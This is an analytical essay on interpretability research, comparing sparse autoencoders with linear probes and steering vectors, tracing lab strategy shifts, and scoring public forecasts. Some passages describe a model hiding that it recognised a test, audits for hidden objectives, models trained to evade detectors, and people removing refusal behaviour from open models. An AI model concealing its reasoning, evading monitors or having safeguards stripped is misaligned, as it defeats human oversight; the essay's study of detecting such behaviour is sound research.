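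*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) is an example of the newer work. The method trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used it in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, where it helped to reveal cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

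The team kept its "basic science of model cognition and generalization", and it has not rejected SAEs. Six months before Lindsey's update, Anthropic called them "a valuable tool" and published a new way of training them. Other researchers at the company have returned to neurons, the units that SAEs were supposed to replace. Ten days before the update, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons could steer open models about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they needed no training.

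### Over-funded and useless are different judgements

In March 2025, DeepMind's team speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in SAEs. In December it wrote that it had cut back because SAEs did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment. The team never concluded that SAEs had failed. Its judgements were about the value of one more researcher on SAEs compared with one more on something else.

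The difference between "over-invested" and "useless" can change what a funder should do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that n researchers working on SAEs produce results worth 10√n, because the first few answer the most valuable questions, and that each researcher on other methods produces results worth 1. If 100 researchers all work on SAEs, their results are worth 100. If 75 of them move to other methods, the total rises to 50 + 75 = 125. If all 100 move, it falls back to 100. So a funder who took "over-invested" to mean "useless" and moved everyone would lose the entire gain.

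A judgement about the value of adding one more researcher also goes out of date when people act on it. In the example, SAE research is badly over-funded with 100 researchers, but once only 25 remain, one more would add about as much there as in any other area. DeepMind was describing the field in early 2025. Someone who cites its judgement in late 2026 as a reason to cut SAE research further needs to know how many people still work on SAEs.

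Similar caution applies to reverse engineering. DeepMind's team found it hard to tell whether this work was overcrowded. The 2025 survey of the field counted far more people working on reverse engineering than on pragmatic work. But its figures predate Anthropic's announcement, and the number of researchers isn't enough to work out what one more would contribute.

### Does a demand for usefulness drive out discovery?

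Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, raised the objection that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen the uses of their theories. It was part of his broader complaint that many safety researchers had settled for small improvements that AI companies might adopt cheaply, and no longer aimed at anything that could solve the problem of misaligned AI. He considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than most of that work, but still a step in the same direction.

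Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that deep learning advanced because researchers set this question aside in favour of performance that was easy to measure. He acknowledged that such explanations are easy to find after the fact. If he is right, a field that organises itself around measurable tasks risks neglecting understanding in the same way.

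DeepMind's team had anticipated the objection and agreed that undirected research might produce the most important breakthroughs. It said that its members disagreed about how much to do, but it thought some of the field should pursue it. However, it expected researchers to do too much of this work even without encouragement, because many enjoy it most, so it wanted the next researcher to move towards practical problems.

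To fix this, the team limited how long researchers could explore without a check. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is promising. Researchers can follow their curiosity during that time, and they look for a task on which their discovery makes a difference only afterwards. A correct, non-trivial prediction about the model can be enough. They may carry on if they still have ideas or see signs of progress, or they may try another approach to the same problem. The team allows more time for subjects in which experiments are slow.

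This answers the charge that researchers must know in advance how a discovery will be used. It does less to address Ngo's main concern, which was ideas that show no sign of working for years. The team replied that persevering with an idea is easier than knowing which ideas deserve it.

DeepMind's leading example also only partly fits its advice. According to the same post, Lindsey's team usually starts with an interesting question or behaviour and tries many techniques until it understands it. The team uses objective tasks mainly to validate a finding at the end, and Lindsey is wary of focusing on them too much. DeepMind regarded this five-person team as unusually successful at exploration and doubted that most researchers could safely follow its example. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is therefore good evidence for working on real safety problems, but weaker evidence for choosing a measurable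 task at the start.

### The case for ambitious interpretability

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), a defence of the goal DeepMind had given up. Gao compared today's methods to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time, because each experiment gives a small and possibly misleading clue. A proper debugger lets programmers see many of their wrong assumptions at once. Gao thought fully understanding a network's mechanism would do the same for researchers, and would be especially useful when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when a model may be scheming.

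Gao also argued that if nobody knows why a fix works, it may stop working without warning when the technology changes. Researchers who understand why it works have a better chance of knowing when it will fail.

Gao also disputed that ambitious work lacks feedback. In one possible test, researchers replace a model's activations with activations predicted from their explanations, and check whether the model still performs well. In another, they disable everything outside the circuit that supposedly produces a behaviour. Every existing technique scored exactly zero on the most demanding tests Gao could think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve.

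Gao cited his team's work on circuit sparsity, which trains models whose components have few connections, as a sign of progress. A 2022 study had explained one simple behaviour of a language model using more than two dozen attention heads, which together contained over 1,500 channels. Gao's team could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team had trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 study examined an existing one. Gao expected that the approach could be extended to existing models, which would be necessary before it could help audit a model like Claude.

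One commenter doubted that the goal was attainable even in principle. To be certain of any answer about a model, researchers would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that made the answer wrong, and a large model contains too much detail for that. They could settle for well-supported answers, but the commenter saw little difference between that and pragmatic interpretability. The commenter still wanted the field to pursue some ambitious projects, because they might produce new capabilities and seemed more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

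A supporter of Gao's position argued that if developers use a practical tool such as a detector to correct a model, they may train the model to evade detection. A deeper understanding of the model might let them fix the cause of the problem instead. The supporter granted that current research was limited, but thought "promising" should mean that it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI.

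Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much time is left and how much of the research AI can do. A funder who thinks future systems will differ greatly from today's also has more reason to side with Gao. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response from later that month, argued that both camps had recognised something important and missed something. It said the pragmatic camp had recognised that research has to be grounded in real behaviour and data.

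Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was harsher about the past. In a comment on DeepMind's post, he thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field's excessive deference to Olah. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. The omission shows that he gave the subject a low priority, but not that he foresaw SAEs losing to linear probes or laboratories cutting back after a few years.

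### What a laboratory's withdrawal reveals

A laboratory's decision about how to use its own staff deserves more weight than an ordinary opinion, because the laboratory bears the consequences of a mistake and its researchers know about unpublished failed experiments. DeepMind's team had developed gated SAEs and released Gemma Scope, so when it called SAEs over-funded, it was arguing against the importance of its own speciality, whereas researchers are more often tempted to argue for it.

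Even so, a funder who had read the published comparisons should not have changed their mind much when the March decision came out. Smith and colleagues cited results from Kantamneni's, Farrell's and Wu's groups, and described their own experiment in the same post. A funder who counted those four results and then the decision based on them would be counting much of the same evidence twice. The decision mainly added the judgement of people who had spent much of the previous year working on SAEs.

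Anthropic's announcement relies more on information that outsiders can't check, because they can't examine the activations of Claude Mythos 5.2 or investigate most incidents themselves. But it is less informative about any particular method, since the first reasons Lindsey gives concern the growing need for practical safety work. A team can leave a promising project because something else has become urgent, and to an outsider that would look the same as leaving a project that had failed.

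Anthropic's circumstances had become urgent. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that three days before Lindsey's update the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. An interpretability team in that position has good reason to help with audits and investigations, whatever it thinks of reverse engineering's long-term prospects. Lindsey also mentions a need to explain the causes of misalignment clearly to the public. A university group has no such obligation and no commercial model to release.

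DeepMind's team denied that it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google. It said it had a lot of autonomy, and pointed out that people outside the AI companies, including Stephen Casper, had argued for a similar approach. The outsiders' agreement is better evidence than the team's denial, because they don't share Google's business interests. The team acknowledged that access to advanced models, training data and computing power affects which projects it chooses. It believed its general approach suited outsiders too, but a funder can accept the approach and still choose different projects.

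A funder can therefore ask whether a laboratory's reason for changing direction also applies to the researchers the funder supports. DeepMind's finding that a linear probe detected harmful requests better than an SAE is just as relevant to a university, but Anthropic's need to investigate its own models is less relevant. If the companies concentrate on such investigations, slower basic research may become a better use of outside money, because fewer people will be doing it.

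These announcements also come late. DeepMind's in December 2025 and Anthropic's in December 2026 both described changes made over the preceding year. As Hendrycks remarked, most people change direction quietly, so an outsider who watches only for announcements will miss many decisions.

### How independent were the decisions?

Six of the eight people who wrote DeepMind's December post had also signed its March post, and a seventh, Joshua Engels, had co-written Kantamneni's critical study of SAE probes. The December post extended the team's earlier reasoning to a larger question, so it was not a second opinion on SAEs.

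DeepMind and Anthropic had also influenced each other. Lindsey, Marks and several Anthropic colleagues commented on drafts of DeepMind's December post, which used an audit by Lindsey's team as its main example. Lindsey and Nanda had both contributed to Sharkey and colleagues' January 2025 review of the field's open problems. Kantamneni later moved to Anthropic and became a lead author on the paper about natural language autoencoders. Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting where Anthropic and Goodfire brought together researchers from companies and universities to discuss the next five years. Even Gao thanked Lindsey and Nanda for comments on his defence of ambitious interpretability.

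Such contact reduces how much an outsider learns from the researchers' agreement, although it doesn't make them wrong, and people who exchange evidence ought to agree more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a method is over-funded. A laboratory has an 80% chance of withdrawing if the method is over-funded and a 40% chance if it isn't, since laboratories also withdraw for other reasons. One withdrawal raises the funder's estimate to 67%. A second withdrawal would raise it to 80% if the second laboratory decided independently, but only to 72% if that laboratory had a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise judged for itself.

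Anthropic evidently did not just copy DeepMind, since it was still developing SAEs 15 months after DeepMind cut back, and its stated reasons came from its own models and incidents. That makes its decision more independent, but Anthropic was also answering a different question. Only DeepMind's March decision is direct evidence that the field had over-invested in SAEs. Two decisions support the claim that complete reverse engineering should not be a leading laboratory's main aim at present, but they came from teams that had discussed the subject with each other.

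OpenAI is a partial counterexample. Gao's defence of ambitious interpretability described work by researchers at the company, though he stressed that the opinion was his own. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI also held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. An executive's interest, like a laboratory's withdrawal, is weak evidence about whether a method works. OpenAI may have wanted the people or the technology for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

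## Who forecast the outcome, and how well did they do?

Before the comparisons with simpler methods came out, few people made numerical forecasts of what SAEs would achieve. Chris Olah wrote in 2023 that enumerative safety had a significant chance of not working, but that forecast can't be scored because "significant" could mean 20% or 80%. The best records are two lists of probabilities that Stephen Casper published in 2024 and a few questions on public forecasting sites.

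### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024, 16 days before Anthropic published its study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Casper listed ten things the paper might do. He expected the first three because researchers had already done them elsewhere. The other seven would have been new, and most would have shown that SAEs could compete with other techniques. He scored the list in *EIS XIII* on the day the paper came out.

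| What the paper might do | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have people check whether the inputs that activate a latent make sense together | 99% | Yes | 0.0001 |
| 2. Turn hand-picked latents up or down to test what they mean | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| 3. Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | 0.0400 |
| 4. Fine-tune the model through its latents and beat methods such as LoRA | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
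| 5. Show that running a model through an SAE removes abilities absent from the SAE's training data | 20% | No | 0.0400 |
| 6. Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| 7. Find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| 8. Detect unusual inputs from the SAE's reconstruction error | 15% | No | 0.0225 |
| 9. Train the model to withstand disturbances to its latents | 10% | No | 0.0100 |
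| 10. Make arbitrary edits to the model, not chosen to suit the latents | 5% | No | 0.0025 |

The probabilities add up to 3.74, so Casper expected three or four successes, and he counted three. In his scoring, the paper gained 1 − p for doing something to which he had given probability p, and lost p for not doing it. If oᵢ is 1 when item i happened and 0 when it did not, the total is

Σ (oᵢ − pᵢ) = 3 − 3.74 = −0.74

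A negative total means the paper did less than he had expected. One reader compared it to a profitable company whose share price falls because investors had hoped for more.

This score grades the paper and is no use for grading Casper. Someone who gave all ten items 30% would have arrived at exactly zero without any idea which of them would happen, and someone who gave them all 0% would have reported a triumphant +3. The usual way to grade a forecaster is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

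B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster gets a Brier score of 0, and one who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Casper's squared errors add up to 0.2226, so his score is about 0.022. Someone who answered 30% every time would have scored 0.21.

Casper's score is excellent, but the questions were fairly easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a high success rate means little if the questions are like whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so forecasters have to be compared with one another. Nobody else seems to have published probabilities for these ten items, but Casper can be compared with a crude rule that gives 90% to everything researchers had done before and 10% to everything else. That rule would have scored 0.01, which is better than Casper's score.

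The paper's shortfall of 0.74 was also small enough to be chance. If the ten items were independent, the number of successes would typically have differed from 3.74 by about one. Casper's figures imply a 33% chance that none of the last seven would happen. He nevertheless wrote that the paper had underperformed, and that he was beginning to suspect Anthropic's interpretability research of "safety washing" (using research to look responsible). He had other reasons for this suspicion, including the publicity around the paper and its lack of baselines, but the shortfall adds very little to them.

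Casper judged his own forecasts. He accepted the paper's safety-related latents as a demonstration of a useful type of task. If he had rejected them, his Brier score would have been 0.082, almost four times as high. He also ruled that the paper had not fixed a harmful behaviour competitively. When a reader asked why the steering experiments didn't count, he said the team had chosen edits to suit its latents and had not compared them with a baseline. He would have preferred a set of edits fixed in advance, but he admitted that a good comparison would be hard because an SAE needs so much computing power before anyone can make an edit.

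His list left out the paper's main question, whether SAEs would work on a commercial model at all. One reader thought this result important in its own right, because the method could have worked less well on larger models. Another noted that independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments but could not test SAEs on a commercial model. The ten items would have given a funder an accurate forecast of the paper's other findings, but not of this one, which was the most valuable.

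### Eight out of ten within a year

Someone then turned the list into a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money. The question, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, had a deadline of 26 May 2025 and required a model roughly as capable as Claude Sonnet. In April 2025 the market price implied a 16% chance. The question's creator presumed the answer was no, gave people a few days to argue otherwise, and resolved it NO on 2 June.

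The traders correctly thought YES was unlikely, but their price of 16% was still too high. Three items had already happened, so a YES needed five of the other seven. If those seven were independent and equally likely, a price of 16% would mean that each had about a 45% chance. Casper had given them an average of 14%, at which the chance of five or more is about one in a thousand. That may be too low, because his figures were for a single paper and many could appear in a year. The items were also linked, since a much better SAE might have achieved several of them at once. But by April only weeks remained, and Kantamneni and colleagues had already published their discouraging results on probing. The price may have stayed high because only 15 people had traded by then, and traders gain little by correcting a play-money price shortly before a market closes.

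A perfect price would not have helped a funder much either, because the threshold of eight was too high to separate failure from success. The answer would still have been NO if SAEs had achieved four of the seven harder items, which would have been a very successful year for the method.

### Would SAEs beat baselines?

In the autumn of 2024, Neel Nanda posted a question on Metaculus, another forecasting site, that was closer to what funders need to know. He asked whether anyone would beat baselines on a downstream task within a year using SAEs or another form of dictionary learning. In October the forecast was 63%. Casper praised the question's rules, called the figure surprisingly low and advised readers to bet on a higher one.

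We could not find how Metaculus resolved the question, and the following year's evidence could support either answer. SAEs did worse in most comparisons in probing, steering and unlearning, but Nanda later said that they beat established methods at generating hypotheses from text, and a judge might have accepted that as a downstream task. A forecast of 63% has a squared error of 0.14 if the answer was yes and 0.40 if it was no. Someone who had followed Casper's advice and gone up to 80% would have an error of 0.04 for yes and 0.64 for no.

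A lot depends on what "beat" means. Nanda had helped find a direction in models' activations that controls whether they refuse requests. Other people then used a variant of the technique to make open models stop refusing, and shared more than 2,000 such models on Hugging Face. Nanda didn't know why people preferred this to ordinary fine-tuning, but said their use of it was enough for him to say it beat baselines on some metric. That standard measures popularity, while the study of SAE probes he co-wrote used a much harder test, in which researchers chose the best method on one set of data and scored it on another. It is reasonable to use both standards for different purposes, but a forecaster has to know which one will settle the question.

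Casper's advice is striking because he was the field's best-known critic on this point. In May he had put the chance that Anthropic's paper would find and fix a harmful behaviour competitively at 25%. In October he gave 60% to a very similar prediction, although it now covered three laboratories and any form of dictionary learning. He had seen stronger demonstrations in the meantime, and he correctly inferred from public hints that Nanda's group at Google DeepMind was working on practical uses. Five months later, the group reported that a linear probe had beaten its SAEs. A forecaster who knows that a capable team is running an experiment has more reason to expect a result soon, but little basis for predicting whether it will be positive.

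Casper's May 2024 list mostly tested whether he could tell that one paper would resemble earlier papers. It contained no case in which a team ran a fair comparison and he had to predict the winner. Even so, a funder in October 2024 might well have trusted him because he had done well on it.

### How "the next paper" spoils a question

Casper's October list had eight predictions about "the next Anthropic, GDM, or OpenAI paper on SAEs" (GDM is Google DeepMind). Each required SAEs to be competitive with suitable baselines. The highest probability was 60%, for fixing a harmful behaviour, followed by 20% each for finding new attacks on a model and detecting anomalies. The eight probabilities added up to 165%.

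Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected in the comments that if his colleagues got a good result on any one of the eight, they would probably publish a paper on just that. Their next paper could just as well be about basic science, a negative result, or a use that Casper had not listed. He concluded that the probabilities should add up to well under 100%, at least for a paper from his own company. His deeper objection was that the answer depended on "what the team decided was a publishable unit of work". He recommended asking instead what would happen by a given date.

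Two people who agree about the science could give different probabilities if one is forecasting a year of papers and the other only the next paper. If both expect a laboratory to publish five SAE papers in a year, in random order, and one of them to fix a harmful behaviour, the first person would say 100% and the second 20%. Casper replied that 1.65 successes matched what he expected, but he accepted part of the criticism and promised not to complain too much if the next paper did only one thing and did it well.

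The deadline soon caused the problem Shah had feared. On 25 October Anthropic published *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a case study on using latents to reduce social bias. It was about SAEs and came from one of the three companies, so read literally, the forecast could end within days. But another commenter had taken Casper to mean the next paper as newsworthy as the one on Claude 3 Sonnet, and this was a much smaller piece of work. The problem hadn't arisen in May, because everyone knew which paper was about to appear.

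People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Nanda argued that Anthropic's March 2025 auditing game had not fulfilled the first and fourth October predictions, because those were about finding and fixing a harmful behaviour and the game was about finding one. He also thought it unclear whether the fix had to use interpretability. An investigator might use latents to identify bad training data and then filter it out, though he guessed that a language model used as a classifier would do the filtering better.

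The game's results on baselines were mixed. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* reports that the best-performing of the three teams that found the hidden goal searched for SAE latents active on a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors". Anthropic later found that an ordinary semantic search for the same sentence found the incriminating documents equally well. But when the starting point was an omelette recipe to which the model had added chocolate, semantic search returned only other recipes, while the latents active on the recipe included some about the biases of reward models. A judge could therefore cite these results to show either that SAEs only matched a baseline or that they beat one.

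The ruling greatly affects Casper's record. His Brier score for the eight October predictions is 0.066 if none came true. If the first and fourth did, it is 0.128, nearly twice as bad. Although he was optimistic about SAEs, he had given the fourth only a 15% chance.

### Writing the question properly

Anthropic has published a research goal that comes close to a well-made forecasting question. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or exceed everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses, and a written report would compare the two sets of findings. Anthropic marked the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. The goal specified a date, a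 task, a baseline and a form of evidence, but Anthropic expressed only "moderate confidence" instead of giving a probability that could be scored, and it judged the result itself.

In October 2024, someone could have posted Casper's 60% prediction as a question like this: *Will researchers show by 31 October 2025 that editing SAE latents removes knowledge about biological weapons from Gemma 2 9B at least as well as established methods do?* The rules might be as follows.

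- **Date.** Any paper that is public by the deadline counts, whoever wrote it and however many others came first.
- **Task.** Accuracy on the 1,273 biology questions that Farrell and colleagues started from has to fall below 30%, where guessing would give 25%.
- **Baseline.** The comparison has to include RMU, the established unlearning method, and ordinary fine-tuning. Each gets the same data and as many attempts at tuning as the SAE. On a broad test of other knowledge, the SAE-edited model may score at most one percentage point below the better of the two.
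- **Judge.** Two researchers with no stake in SAEs, named when the question opens, decide whether a paper qualifies, and a third breaks ties. The paper's code has to be public so that they can rerun it.

This version is narrower than Casper's, which covered any harmful behaviour. A funder who cares about the general claim would need several questions like this one, covering different behaviours and models.

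A NO answer is still ambiguous, because the question resolves NO both if researchers run the comparison and SAEs lose and if nobody runs it. It would be better to ask separately whether anyone will publish a qualifying comparison by the deadline and whether SAEs will match the baselines if someone does. A forecaster who answers 40% and 50% to those questions would give the original only 20%, which could be mistaken for a low opinion of SAEs when most of the doubt is about whether anyone will test them. A funder can remove that doubt by paying for the experiment.

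A carefully worded question may still attract too few people to produce a useful forecast. In 2024 an SAE researcher opened the Manifold market *Do Anthropic's training updates make SAE features as interpretable?*, which specified the models, the rating procedure and the required level of statistical significance. It had attracted two traders, and its price stood at 50%. Vaguer questions on bigger subjects have attracted hundreds of traders. A funder who wants good forecasts on narrow questions will probably have to pay forecasters.

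### Forecasts that are still open

The most popular of those grander questions closes at the end of this month. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, asked whether anyone would find, inside a language model, a useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006, before deep learning took off. A stored fact such as the Eiffel Tower's location does not qualify, because programmers could already represent such facts. Neither does a map of places or an old statistical algorithm that the model has learned. He wanted to know whether researchers would understand any of what lets language models do things that older AI could not.

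The price on Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency* was 26% when 789 people had traded. Another copy of the same market shows 11% and 802 traders. Traders are largely predicting Yudkowsky's opinion, because he will decide the answer by personal judgement. He sold his own shares to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. One trader, who worked on interpretability and hoped to do the research himself, asked for an example of a behaviour whose explanation would count. Yudkowsky suggested "being able to talk like a person", and the trader asked for something narrower. Others have suggested results that might count, including a study's finding that simple transformers used an optimisation algorithm that its researchers described as novel.

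A YES would be a major advance in basic science, but a funder couldn't conclude from it that interpretability had made any model safer. Interpretability can also improve safety without counting toward a YES, as with the probes that now screen conversations for misuse.

Another open market is on whether researchers will fully understand a model by 2028, the goal that *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends. Its creator wanted the price to indicate whether this was a good research direction. He would count a solution in which AI assistants did much of the work, but not one that a hostile AI found for itself after taking over. A critic replied that ambitious research could be useful without reaching its stated goal, for example if rigorous study of small systems tested the assumptions about activations that SAEs depend on. The creator answered that a market needs a clear criterion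 and invited the critic to write a different one.

The critic's point matters more for funding. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of complete success and a 40% chance of producing something useful along the way. A market on complete success would trade at 5%, which could discourage funders from supporting a worthwhile project.

Company leaders have set bolder targets. Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, predicts that researchers will fully decode neural networks by 2028, according to Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He thought looking inside models might let researchers block jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge a model has.

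Nobody can currently tell whether a method meets Amodei's target of detecting most problems, because nobody knows how many problems remain undiscovered. To make the target measurable, an independent team could hide 100 behaviours in models and agree that an investigator using interpretability must find at least 80, with no more than a fixed number of false alarms, and must do better than an investigator without it. In AuditBench, the agent found the planted behaviour a little over half the time with the best tools, which did not use the model's internals. This suggests the target is a long way off. Anthropic's latest plans leave little time to reach it, since the work that Lindsey described as having an effect in 6 to 18 months would mature between June 2027 and June 2028.

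The Manifold market *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get* concerns revenue from mechanistic interpretability in 2028. Its 16 traders put a 64% chance on at least one company earning $10 million or more, and 5% on at least one earning $1 billion or more. The market's creator will estimate the answer himself, even when it is unclear what the revenue was for. Revenue would show that customers had adopted something, but they might have bought it to make better products or to study proteins rather than for safety.

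Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* is a badly designed forecasting question. The title is about the percentage solved today, but the market resolves YES when there is a general consensus that the work is finished, and otherwise stays open indefinitely. As one user told its creator, the market's price probably won't show what he wanted to find out.

### How well can anyone predict research?

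Interpretability has produced too few scored forecasts to show who is good at making them. Other fields have more experience, for example with reviewers' scores of grant applications. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best fifth and found that the scores predicted productivity poorly within this group.

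Reviewers can recognise weak proposals but struggle to rank strong ones. A funder choosing between SAEs, probes and steering vectors in 2024 faced that difficulty, because capable people were working on all three. Citations, which the SAE papers received in very large numbers, are also a poor guide to a paper's value for safety.

Forecasters have done better at predicting whether published results will replicate. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran prediction markets on replications of 41 psychology studies. The markets correctly predicted 71% of the outcomes, compared with 58% for a survey of the same people. When Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled 103 replications from four projects, the markets were right 73% of the time and surveys did almost as well. Unlike with Casper's October list, a known team was going to run a known test for each of these questions and publish the answer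 either way. A planned comparison of SAEs with linear probes would have suited this kind of forecasting, and a survey of researchers might have been nearly as informative as a market.

Researchers have also tested whether language models can predict the results of AI experiments. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) showed a model two research ideas, such as two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot, and asked which would score higher on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 for the task and gave it access to earlier papers, and it was right 77% of the time. On a subset about language processing, it scored 64%, while human experts scored 49%, about the same as chance. Models without the special training also did no better than chance, but they were far weaker than those available now.

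"Will a probe on SAE latents beat logistic regression on these datasets?" is this kind of question. It isn't a fair test of a current model, because the model has probably read the answer. A funder could instead ask models about experiments that grantees have designed but not yet run, save the predictions, and build up a track record within a few months for very little money.

Surveys of safety researchers provide much weaker evidence. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on importance and tractability. Such ratings show a funder what experts currently favour, and experts surveyed in mid-2024, when enthusiasm for SAEs was at its height, would presumably have favoured SAEs. The ratings also have no set date for checking them. A funder could instead ask the same people for the probability that a named method will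 beat a named baseline by next December. Answering would take them little longer, and a year later the funder would know whose opinion to weigh more heavily.

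## Which early signs carried information?

In 2024 a funder could have judged SAEs without running any experiments, by looking at how researchers tested them, what they measured and who used them. Seven such signs are worth checking against the record. To be useful, a sign had to be visible before the field committed most of its effort, roughly between October 2023 and July 2024, and had to distinguish SAEs from linear probes and steering vectors, which later became working safety tools. Some of the best-known criticisms of SAEs fail one or both criteria.

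### Missing comparisons and untried rivals

When the first SAE papers appeared in autumn 2023, nobody had compared SAEs with other methods on a downstream task. The lack of comparisons meant little then, because every method lacks them when it is a few weeks old. It meant more by May 2024, when Anthropic had trained an SAE with 34 million latents on a commercial model but had compared it with steering vectors in only a few case studies.

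Steering vectors were compared with other methods early. By December 2023, Nina Rimsky and colleagues had tested them alongside system prompts and fine-tuning in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Linear probes are easy to compare with alternatives, since anyone can run a different classifier on the same labelled data.

A related sign is a simple alternative method that nobody has tried. For SAEs, the alternatives included a linear probe, a prompt and a vector made from two contrasting sentences, all of which existed before the first SAE paper. This sign is more useful to a funder than a general lack of comparisons because it points to a specific experiment to fund. It can also be harder to spot. For example, Marks wanted a fair comparison for SHIFT but overlooked the option of deleting gendered words from the biographies. A funder might do better to ask someone from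 another field how they would solve the problem.

Both signs distinguished SAEs from the other two methods, and both were visible early enough to use in a forecast. But they are nearly the same sign, because a team that runs no comparisons hasn't tested any rivals.

### A measure of progress tied to no goal

In most of machine learning, researchers can tell whether a method is improving from an easily measured number, such as its error on new data. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had spent a long time looking for such a number for SAEs without finding a satisfactory one. The following January, Anthropic's interpretability team wrote on its publication site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that it kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that they were the "true features". These were unusually plain warnings for funders to get from the researchers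 themselves, but the field went on ranking SAEs by sparsity and reconstruction.

A later experiment suggests that these numbers can be poor measures of progress toward the original aim. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained four SAE designs on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But the TopK design recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

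The task was hard but possible. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Another design, BatchTopK, recovered three of the 3,200 features but still explained about two thirds of the variance, so someone who looked only at reconstruction would have concluded that it was working reasonably well.

The obvious way to judge a probe for harmful requests is by how many it catches, and a steering vector by how much it changes the model's behaviour. These measures can also mislead. A linear probe for Gemini did well on ordinary prompts but missed nearly every attack hidden in a long prompt. But researchers could discover that failure by changing the test data, because they were already measuring something they wanted. By contrast, nobody could say what an auditor would gain if an SAE explained 80% of the variance instead of 70%.

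This sign was visible from the first month and clearly separated SAEs from the other two methods. A funder could check it in one conversation by asking what a grantee would be able to do if the number improved.

### Latents that miss cases

The next group of signs consists of ways SAEs failed to do what their inventors said they did. The most important failure for safety is that a latent may fail to activate when its concept is present.

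Researchers can easily overlook how often a latent misses the concept it seems to represent, because they usually work out what it means by reading texts on which it is active. Those texts show its false alarms but not the cases it missed. In July 2024 Anthropic distinguished specificity, the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active, from sensitivity, the probability that the latent is active when the concept is present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent is active on 50 texts, of which 45 are about fraud. Its specificity is 90%, so it looks reliable to anyone who reads only those 50 texts. But if the collection contains 300 texts about fraud, its sensitivity is only 15%.

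To measure sensitivity, Anthropic had Claude rate how relevant each of four concepts was to 160,000 snippets of text. The Golden Gate Bridge turned up too rarely to test its latent. The other three latents did not fully match the broad concepts the team had associated with them, and there was some evidence that several latents covered each topic.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified feature absorption, a cause of missed cases that follows from how researchers train SAEs. It happens when one feature never occurs without another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions s and w, each of length 1. Its activation on the word "short" is then s + w.

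A readable SAE would have one latent for each direction, and both would be active on "short" with strength 1. Under the loss given earlier, the sparsity penalty would be 2λ. The SAE can reduce the penalty to about 1.41λ, and still reconstruct perfectly, by giving the second latent the direction s + w, which has length √2, and keeping the first latent inactive on this word. The first latent still responds to "sand" and "sister", so it looks like a latent for words that start with S, but it doesn't respond to "short".

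Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

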